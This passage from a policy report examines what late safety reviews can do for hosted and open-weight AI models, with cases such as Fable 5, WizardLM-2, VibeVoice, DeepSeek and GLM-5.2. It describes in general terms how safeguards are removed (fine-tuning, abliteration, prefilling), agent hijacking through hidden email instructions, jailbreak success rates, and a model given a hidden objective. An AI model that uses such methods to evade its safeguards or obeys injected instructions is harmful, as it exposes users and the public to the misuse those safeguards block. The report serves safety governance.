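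The fix was a new classifier trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks this one technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

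A block rate above 99% is less final than it sounds if someone can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

In practice the developer could notice the failed attempts and close the account, which is why filters work better with monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. The figure also covers only the technique that Amazon found. Anthropic expects people to find other bypasses and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to them.

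The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but published no rate, so we can't say how much legitimate work the classifier disrupts. Even a low rate could matter, because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If 100 out of a million daily coding requests used the forbidden technique, a classifier that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest would block about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 50 for every dangerous one it caught.

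Anthropic accepts some of these errors on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still gets harmless answers. It had already made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Within days of the return, some users complained that the model was refusing basic biology questions and restricting their coding more than before, according to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On August 7 Anthropic loosened a separate set of biology safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, this cut the number of biology questions the system handed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic can keep making such adjustments as long as it hosts the model.

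The restored service also came with conditions. Anthropic promised to work with the government on security protocols and to report malicious activity, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the restrictions back, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

### What makes withdrawal costly

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few customers can have built much on it, and the company's other models kept running. O'Brien and colleagues similarly point out that few customers depended on two older models when their developers withdrew them. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. The longer a model stays in service, the more people a shutdown hurts, which is a reason to finish a late review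 quickly even if the developer can switch the model off at any time.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for more than a year, from the models users could choose. Some users had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to its warm manner. They complained so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

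This was a product decision, not a response to an emergency, so OpenAI could give in to users without ignoring a known danger. But the episode suggests that withdrawing a model for safety could be hard when users like the trait that makes it risky. The warmth people missed in August was close to the flattery OpenAI had tried to reduce in April. A developer that expects such a reaction may choose a milder correction than the evidence warrants, or delay it.

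#### Partner clouds

Many businesses reach a hosted model through a cloud company instead of its developer. The cloud company may pass requests on to the developer or run the model on its own machines. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to keep a record of every place where a model runs, and to require partners by contract to carry out corrections. Otherwise a model could stay available through a partner after the developer has switched it off.

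Cloud partners also complicate restoring a withdrawn model. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1 but could promise customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds only that access would follow as quickly as possible. Businesses that had bought the model through those clouds had to wait for both Anthropic and their cloud supplier.

#### Pinned versions

Developers often let business customers pin a model, which means continuing to use one dated version while newer ones come out. Customers pin a version so that the model doesn't change after they have tested their software with it. Pinning can protect them from a bad update, but it also keeps them from getting a good one. If a review finished after release finds a flaw in the January version and the developer fixes it in the March version, customers who pinned the January version still have the flaw.

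The developer can force customers off an old version because it still runs that version itself, but their software may then stop working properly. The developer could also put a new filter in front of every version at once. That avoids a sudden change of model, though a filter designed for the newest version may miss something that an older version does.

#### Flaws in the fallback

How much a correction achieves depends on what replaces the model. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The new classifier causes a lot of inconvenience for little gain in safety if Anthropic is right that these abilities are widespread and mostly harmless. If the government was right to worry about them, some of the requests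 it worried about now go to another model that can also answer them, unless that model's own safeguards block them.

Banks face the same problem when they return to an earlier model, but they can usually check a credit model's old predictions against loans that customers have since repaid or defaulted on. An AI developer has no comparable record of how an older model might respond to a new kind of attack. Before relying on an older model, the developer should at least run the test that the newer model failed on it too. If the older model also fails, the developer may have to withdraw several generations of models at once, which would be much more disruptive for customers.

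### What survives a shutdown

Switching off a hosted model doesn't undo what people have already done with its answers. Programmers may have put its code into products, including code with security holes, and patients may have acted on its medical advice. If the model found a vulnerability in a bank's software, whoever asked for it still knows where it is. If the developer kept logs and can find the harmful answers among millions of ordinary ones, it can warn the people affected, and the bank can then fix its software.

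#### Models trained on the outputs

Developers use some outputs to train other models. In distillation, a student model learns some of a teacher model's abilities by training on its answers. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. A rival can do it without permission, and without the teacher's weights, by sending a hosted model many questions and saving the replies.

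In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages nearly 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary heavy users. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter because its rivals may use the results to compete with it. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the developers' models learned from Claude.

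Distillation weakens one of the main safety arguments for hosting. If Anthropic had shut Claude down, any models already trained on those exchanges would have kept what they had learned. A student model doesn't necessarily inherit the teacher's safeguards, particularly the outer filters, which are separate from the model. If the student's developer publishes its weights, some of the hosted model's abilities can no longer be recalled, as with any open-weight model. Semafor named distillation as one of the risks if the Chinese government had gained access to Mythos.

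Limiting users and how often they can query a hosted model can slow a rival's attempt to distill it, as can monitoring for many accounts that ask similar questions. But these measures have to work while the rival is collecting answers, because a review that finds the problem a month later can only stop further collection and can't recover the answers the rival already has.

#### Stolen weights

Theft would turn a hosted model into an open-weight one without its developer's consent, and none of the five corrections would reach the thief's copy. The developer could still shut down its official service, but that would take the model away from lawful users while the thief kept a working copy. The developer would do more good by finding out what the stolen model can do and warning the people it could harm.

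A developer may also have to withdraw its hosted model because another developer's model was released or stolen. O'Brien and colleagues imagine that someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and attackers use it to invent prompts that get past the filters on a different company's hosted model. The second company has to withdraw its model because it can't fix the holes as fast as the attackers find them. It restores service only after obtaining a copy of the leaked model and training its defenses against it.

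#### Actions that agents have already taken

An AI agent can act on systems that its developer doesn't control, by sending emails, buying things, changing files or running programs on other companies' computers. Shutting down the model stops the agent from taking new actions but doesn't reverse the ones it has already taken. The agent could also have started an ordinary program that keeps running without any AI.

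Knight Capital had a similar problem after it disconnected its router, but it knew which trades it had made. An AI developer may know only that an agent sent a command to an outside service, and must then ask the service's owner what the command did. Undoing the agent's actions may require the cooperation of many owners, some of whom don't know that an agent was in their systems.

Developers can reduce this kind of residual harm mainly by setting limits before anything goes wrong. They can require an agent to ask a person before it spends money or deletes a file, restrict the outside systems it can reach, and record each action so that someone can reverse it later. Such limits are most valuable while a safety review is still under way, because the finished review can only change what the agent does afterward.

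## Why can open weights not be recalled, and what can still be done?

People who have downloaded a model's weights can change their copy, build it into other software and pass it on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that none of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

Popular models spread fast. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in a journal in March 2026, puts the model's downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month, or about 4,000 an hour. At that rate, if OpenAI took six hours to delete its upload after finding a serious flaw, the model would be downloaded roughly 25,000 more times. The number of people with a copy could be much lower, because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly,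 or higher, because one download can supply a whole company.

### Where the weights go

Some people upload exact copies, called mirrors, to other pages or sites. Others compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, so it runs on cheaper hardware. People also fine-tune models for particular tasks or merge several into one, and others then build on the results.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, collected about 2.1 million public model pages from Hugging Face in October 2025 and found more than a million links between a model and another derived from it. They traced 1,916 original models whose licences banned certain harmful uses and found 133,812 descendants within ten generations, an average of about 70 per original model.

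*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models account for 21% of Hugging Face downloads, models with further general training for 16% and compressed models for 4%. The pages for these derivatives stay up when a developer deletes its original upload.

Private copies don't appear in any of these counts. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified networks cut off from the internet, without any relationship with OpenAI. A criminal can also keep a copy on a disconnected computer.

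### Why a patch does not replace a recall

The developer can repair the weights and publish a new version, but each user has to hear about it, download it, test it and replace the old one. Tse and colleagues stress that there is no guarantee that people who build on a model will do this. A company that fine-tuned the flawed version also has to repeat its fine-tuning on the repaired one.

The repair reaches fewer people with each generation of derivative models. Suppose 70% of the people at each step switch to the repaired version, and each can switch only after the person before them has. The repair then reaches a third-generation derivative in 34% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

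A patch can protect careful users from a model's mistakes, such as insecure code, but people who misuse the model on purpose will keep the old version.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still recommends replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one, because this can make the old model obsolete sooner. The replacement should work best if it is also better at ordinary tasks, since most people will then switch for reasons unrelated to safety.

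### How people remove a model's safeguards

As with hosted models, refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around the model's abilities. More fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

An attacker can undo a model's safety training with little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps, each made after the model processes a few examples. *Deep Ignorance* reports that models given ordinary safety training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps by an attacker. Even techniques designed to resist tampering have consistently failed within several hundred steps.

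Users can also damage safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data made models less safe. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products might weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

Only one person has to remove the safeguards, because everyone else can download the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* refers to thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It also reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

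How much this matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two Chinese open-weight models did about as well, so gpt-oss-120b probably added less danger than its score alone suggests.

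### WizardLM-2, April 2024

Two models that Microsoft tried to withdraw show how little a developer can undo. The first, WizardLM-2, came from a team at Microsoft Research Asia. Its page gives a release date of April 15, 2024, and Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours.

The team explained the takedown in a post of April 16, quoted by Android Authority. It apologized for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step in Microsoft's release process, and said it hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, relaying a report by The Information, says a Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before Microsoft publishes it. Microsoft declined to comment, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety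 Test*.

Several people had downloaded the model before it disappeared. The file history on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page shows that a user uploaded a copy of the largest published version on April 16, the day of the apology. More than two years later, in July 2026, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page still offered that copy and listed 9,808 downloads for the previous month.

The withdrawal also drew attention to WizardLM-2. The cloud company OctoAI had started running the model for its customers just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from Reddit users who assumed that the missing toxicity test meant the model was toxic.

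OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 and had another company, Vijil, test it for toxicity. The model passed 98.33% of the tests on average, against 89.46% for the Mixtral model it was based on. OctoAI also gave a total of 92.93% for an older Mixtral chat model, but that model's results in the nine test categories average 98.5%. WizardLM-2 therefore probably did about as well as the older chat model, although the published totals make it look much better.

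These results are reassuring about insults, threats and sexual content, but OctoAI had a commercial interest in them, and the tests didn't measure whether the model could help someone carry out an attack. Teiss reported in *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* that Microsoft's team had promised to finish its own test quickly and then re-release the model. A bad result could have stopped the second release, but copies from the first would have stayed in circulation.

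### VibeVoice, August and September 2025

VibeVoice turns text into speech and can produce long conversations between several realistic voices. Microsoft (2025) dates the project's public release to August 25, 2025. The weights of the large version, VibeVoice-7B, followed a day later, according to the update log of a community copy on GitHub (2025).

Microsoft deleted the large model and the project's code on September 4, nine days after publishing the weights. A day later it restored the project's page without the code. In a statement preserved by a community backup on the Python software-sharing site PyPI (2025), Microsoft said it had found people using VibeVoice in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

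Microsoft could never have reached that point for the copies people already had, and someone made a public backup on the day of the deletion. Microsoft has since dropped the condition from its statement, which now says only that the company has removed the code.

Neither version says what the misuse was. Microsoft was probably worried about people imitating real voices, judging by its next model, a smaller and faster one released in December. Microsoft (2025) supplied that model's voices in a preprocessed form to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team.

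The large model remained easy to find. A user posted it on Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B* page after getting the weights from ModelScope, another model-sharing site. The user argued that Microsoft's MIT licence allowed anyone to redistribute them, and invited any rights holder who disagreed to file a copyright complaint. The page was still up in May 2026. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice* page offers a copy of someone else's copy, and AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* mirror has restored the code that Microsoft removed.

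In August 2026, people could also download Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which may be easier to use than the original because it works with a widely used programming library. Microsoft also withdrew only part of the release. Its documentation, as mirrored in GitCode's *VibeVoice-TTS*, marks the large model as "Disabled" but links to the weights of a smaller one. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection listed the smaller model with 35,100 downloads in July 2026.

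Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 within hours and the large VibeVoice model after nine days, yet both remained available. Withdrawing a model faster may reduce the number of people who get a copy, but any one of them can upload it again for others to download. Both models came from a famous company and attracted a lot of interest, so an obscure model might disappear more completely.

### What hosting sites can do

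A hosting site can delete a developer's upload and any copies it finds. The UK AI Security Institute expects this to slow a model's spread but not reverse it.

The Microsoft cases don't show how well a site could remove copies if it tried hard. Copies of both models stayed on Hugging Face, one of the sites Microsoft had deleted them from, under names that anyone could search for. Hugging Face could find exact copies automatically by comparing files with the originals. But compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its files, so a simple comparison would miss most derivatives. According to Hugging Face (2026), the site had more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in 2025, far too many to check by hand.

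A site also needs a reason to remove a copy. Microsoft published WizardLM-2 under the Apache 2.0 licence and VibeVoice under the MIT licence, both of which let people share copies, so the uploaders could argue that they weren't infringing copyright. Hugging Face could still remove the models under its own rules, but only if it decided they were dangerous enough.

### What a licence can do

A developer can publish weights under a licence that bans certain uses, such as surveillance or fraud. If a company breaks the terms, the developer can threaten to sue it. This gives honest businesses a reason to comply, but it won't deter someone willing to commit fraud.

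Most of the popular models don't have such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 used permissive licences, which allow almost any use. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy, made up 3.4%.

Restrictions in the original licence tend to disappear from the pages of derivative models. For example, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that the Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. But nothing in the weights enforces this, so it depends on whoever publishes a derivative to copy the terms onto its page.

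Xu and colleagues measured how often people do so. The share of derivatives that still show restrictions halves about every 1.31 generations:

*share still showing restrictions after n generations ≈ 0.5^(n ÷ 1.31)*

This gives about 59% after one generation, 20% after three and 2.5% after seven. They also checked whether public information was enough to work out a derivative's status. It was enough for 38% of models one generation from the original, more than half at some points between the second and fourth generations, and 9% at the seventh.

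These figures describe what an outsider can see, not how many people broke the rules. A restriction may still apply legally even if someone has left it off a page. But a developer or regulator that can't tell which terms apply will struggle to enforce them.

More restrictions disappear when people build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of the links they traced from models to applications replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that AI-specific licences carried over in only 4.2% of such links. The second figure may overstate the problem, since developers usually give an application an ordinary software licence even if it contains a model with stricter terms.

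Hosting sites could make licences easier to trace. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that automatically gives a derivative the licence of the model it came from. The rule helped little unless the site enforced it almost perfectly, because many model families start without a clear licence. Requiring a licence declaration wherever one was missing helped even with moderate enforcement. This requirement would improve records on public sites, but it wouldn't affect private copies.

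### Cloud companies and the cost of computing

The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people rent the hardware or pay a cloud company to run the model for them. The cloud company can monitor users, add filters or stop offering the model, as a developer can with its own hosted model. These measures affect only the company's own customers, but if all the major cloud companies refused to run a dangerous model, many people would lose their easiest way of using it.

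But cloud companies don't have to withdraw a model when its developer does. OctoAI kept running WizardLM-2 after the withdrawal and listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", which a customer looking for withdrawn models could easily have missed. Featherless, another cloud company, still offered the model on its *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024) page in May 2026. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear a proportionate share of the legal responsibility for foreseeable harm. This would give cloud companies a financial reason to take a developer's warning seriously.

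Tse and colleagues think hardware costs limit misuse of the largest open-weight models mainly to people and organizations with substantial resources. These may still include criminal groups and hostile governments, which could be the most dangerous users.

Compression reduces this protection. WizardLM-2 has 141 billion weights, which take up about 282 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* page has a compressed copy of roughly 88 gigabytes. The compressed model may give slightly worse answers, but it needs less than a third of the memory.

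### Can developers build safeguards into the weights?

Because filters and monitoring aren't included with a downloaded model, some researchers are trying to make the weights themselves harder to misuse. The developer has to build in these safeguards before releasing the weights. A review finished after release might show that the model should have had one, but the developer can add it only to the next version.

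#### Filtering the training data

A model that never learned something dangerous can't reveal it when someone removes its refusals. *Deep Ignorance* tested this idea by removing biology texts related to biological weapons from the training data and training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

The strictest version of the filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version had a small AI model review some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the resulting models did about as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data.

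The team then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker might, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text. This took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models still substantially resisted the tampering, and withstood more than ten times as much of it as models with earlier defenses.

The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing is scrambled when it deals with a dangerous topic. The two methods have different weaknesses.

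| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on relevant biology text | Largely held | Failed much sooner | Largely held |
| Giving the model a document that contains the answer | Failed | Held | Held |
| Fine-tuning and a document together | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The failure in the last row is less serious than it looks if the attacker has to find the document first. As *Deep Ignorance* notes, someone who can search for dangerous information can read it without a model's help. But a capable model might explain a difficult document or combine several into a plan, and multiple-choice questions can't measure that. The questions also covered harmless facts that stand in for knowledge about weapons, not the ability to make a weapon.

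It is unclear how well filtering works for larger models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study that found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. A model might also infer missing facts from related ones that the filter let through. Filtering seems better at removing knowledge of a whole scientific field than at changing general behavior, such as a tendency to be abusive. It may be a poor way to prevent hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

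Filtering training data is also hard to combine with a late review. If reviewers find dangerous knowledge in a finished model, the developer can't filter it out without training a new model from scratch, and the published model will still contain it.

#### Training models to resist tampering

Circuit breaking is one of several methods that developers apply after a model has learned dangerous material. These methods cost less than training a new model, but their protection has proved fragile. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The UK AI Security Institute says people can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

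Many of these methods assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model, but attackers can get around them without any training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined two ways to do this. Abliteration suppresses the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, and prefilling supplies the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The paper found that existing defenses made models safer initially but didn't remove the harmful knowledge they had gained in their original training.

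It also proposes including abliteration in the safety training so that the model becomes resistant to it. This defense made both abliteration and fine-tuning less successful. The result is promising, but earlier defenses also looked good until someone tried an attack their designers hadn't considered.

Researchers often can't compare defenses because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defenses. Shared tests should make exaggerated claims easier to spot, though a defense that passes them could still fail against other attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it more expensive. That can still be useful if most attackers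 have little money or skill.

#### Locking the weights

In principle, a developer could publish encrypted weights that run only on approved chips. Each chip would decrypt the weights in a protected area and stop running the model if the developer withdrew permission. This would come close to a real recall, as long as nobody extracted the decrypted weights. A single successful attacker could publish an unlocked copy, which the developer could not control.

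*The Open-Weight Paradox* favors putting controls in hardware because inspectors can check physical chips, whereas people can copy weights instantly. It also warns that governments could use such controls for censorship or political repression. It therefore proposes requiring several countries to agree before anyone activates a restriction. The arrangement would include public logs and independent audits, and would expire unless the countries renewed it.

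Using this to recall AI models is still only a policy proposal. It would also remove much of what people value about open weights, since users could no longer count on keeping a model that nobody can switch off. It would not affect models such as gpt-oss-120b, whose unlocked weights people already have, unless chips also blocked unapproved models.

#### Fingerprinting models

A developer can hide a recognizable pattern, or watermark, in a model's weights. Researchers can also compare two models for signs that one descends from the other. Either kind of fingerprinting could help a hosting site find renamed or altered copies of a withdrawn model, or help investigators who obtain a criminal group's copy identify the model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) applies a related technique to fill in missing information about models, which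 could help restore the licence terms that Xu and colleagues found had been lost.

The UK AI Security Institute says people can get around these methods with some effort, but compares them to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, which remain useful even though some criminals wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is getting model-sharing sites to build the methods into their systems. A site that did so could check every new upload against a list of withdrawn models, but it could not check private copies.

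## What can a safety review finished after release still achieve?

A safety review finished after release is too late to stop the first users from getting the model. What it can still change depends on who controls the model by then.

The developer of a hosted model can respond to the results by patching the flaw, restricting who may use the model or for what, withdrawing the model, or leaving it alone, which is the right decision if the review finds nothing serious. A review might also show that a safeguard is too strict, as Anthropic concluded about Fable 5's biology filters. The developer keeps these options for as long as it hosts the model, so even a review that finishes six months late can lead to a withdrawal.

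With open weights, most of the remaining decisions belong to other people.

| What a late review can prompt | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A warning to users | The reviewer or the developer | People who want to exploit the flaw learn about it too |
| Removal from public sites and cloud services | The companies that run them | Private copies keep working |
| Filters and monitoring in products that use the model | The companies that sell the products | Each company protects only its own product |
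| Preparation by likely victims | Software makers, banks, hospitals, governments | They may not finish before an attack |
| A safer next release | The developer | The earlier model stays in circulation |

Preparation is especially useful because it works even against an attacker who already has the weights. If a review shows that a downloadable model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, companies can look for such flaws in their own products before attackers do.

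### What only real use reveals

Late reviewers can learn from what people have actually done with the model. This helps most with rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. If testers hold 10,000 typical conversations with it before release, the chance that they see no such failure is:

*0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%*

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, testers would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. If the public then has five million conversations a day with the chatbot, it will give dangerous advice about 50 times a day. Good testers do better than this calculation suggests because they concentrate on risky subjects, but they have to guess which subjects those are.

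Real use also includes the tools and prompting methods that people invent after the first review. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may release a series of small updates without reviewing each one. Some harms, such as the loss of skilled workers in a critical industry, take months or years to develop, so no one could observe them in a test before release.

### Why monitoring is difficult

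This evidence helps only if someone collects it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) catalogs what practitioners find difficult about monitoring, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in the spring of 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as NIST AI 800-4. It doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

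One obstacle is that people don't agree on what to measure. Participants asked whether anyone had recorded a model's performance at the start, because without that record, a reviewer who finds bad advice in 2% of conversations can't tell whether the model has got worse. It can also be hard to tell which answers are bad. Experts have to judge them, which is slow and expensive, and for some questions nobody has a reliable answer to compare with.

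The evidence is also scattered among the developer, the cloud company and the business that built an app on the model, each of which sees only part of what happens. Rao and colleagues note that the law may forbid these companies to share logs containing personal data without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. An outside reviewer is likely to see the least. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues cite, several teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had given a model, and the team without access to the training data failed. People who review open-weight models usually lack that access too, since most developers publish the weights but not the data.

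Complaints and news reports can fill some of the gaps, but they are a biased sample. Workshop participants expected mainly unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys, and observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on press coverage. A harm that affects thousands of people slightly may never appear in complaints or news reports.

Close monitoring is also expensive, qualified staff are scarce, and companies have little incentive to report incidents that make them look bad. One participant said that an organization can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

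Workshop participants also asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list this question as unresolved. The reviews of the past two years suggest that the one who can act is often someone other than the reviewer.

### Two developers that reported late

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card 22 days later, on April 16, though the review itself may have been on time. Google did not withdraw the model after publishing the card. In a technical report that June, it said that the model had not reached the level of hacking ability it considers critical but had passed an earlier warning threshold. In response, Google planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards. Google hosted the model and could have restricted it at any time in those months, but outsiders couldn't judge whether it should until they had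 the results.

DeepSeek took longer, publishing safety results for R1 in the journal Nature in September 2025, eight months after it released the model's weights for free. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), DeepSeek used both standard tests and its own to examine R1 and V3, a general model from December 2024, and found that open-source models were particularly vulnerable to attack. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of an early version of GPT-4o. But tech360.tv reported a finding that R1 was "relatively unsafe" without external risk control, meaning safeguards that run outside the model.

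A company that runs R1 can act on that finding by adding its own filters. A company that adopted the model in January had to work out for itself that it needed filters, or go without them for eight months.

Outside experts reviewed DeepSeek's paper before Nature published it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that their comments led DeepSeek to explain more about the model's training data and safety. The review improved the public record, but the referees couldn't require changes to the released model. The article *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* still lists limited safety evaluations among the paper's faults.

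### Outside tests of open-weight models

Later in September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own tests of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four US models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two main safety results, both for R1-0528, the most secure of the three.

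One was about agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The other was about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

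These results gave businesses a good reason not to let a DeepSeek agent read untrusted email without extra protection. But many people had already adopted the models. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

CAISI isn't entirely neutral. Its duties include strengthening American leadership in AI, and its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". Some of its tests are private, but other researchers can still check many of the results because they can download the same weights.

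#### GLM-5.2: a review within weeks

CAISI worked much faster on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, and NIST (2026) published it on July 17, a month after the release. It provided evidence on hacking ability, agent hijacking and safeguards, areas where, according to CAISI, Z.ai had reported no results of its own.

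CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of 10 tasks that asked it to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. This suggests that its refusals depend on whether a request sounds malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did.

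The results on hijacking were better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. A business that wants an agent to handle its email could therefore use the report to choose GLM-5.2 over another open-weight model, and a bank's security team could use the same report to prepare for attacks.

CAISI tested only what people could get out of the model through prompts, and describes the results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. Someone who removes the refusals altogether could do more.

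#### How long defenders have

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested GLM-5.2, along with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July, compares both with earlier hosted models to estimate how soon anyone can download a model with dangerous hacking skills.

The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and allowed five attempts at each. It also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

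| Model | Short tasks: did about as well as | Network attack: got about as far as |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

From these results, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

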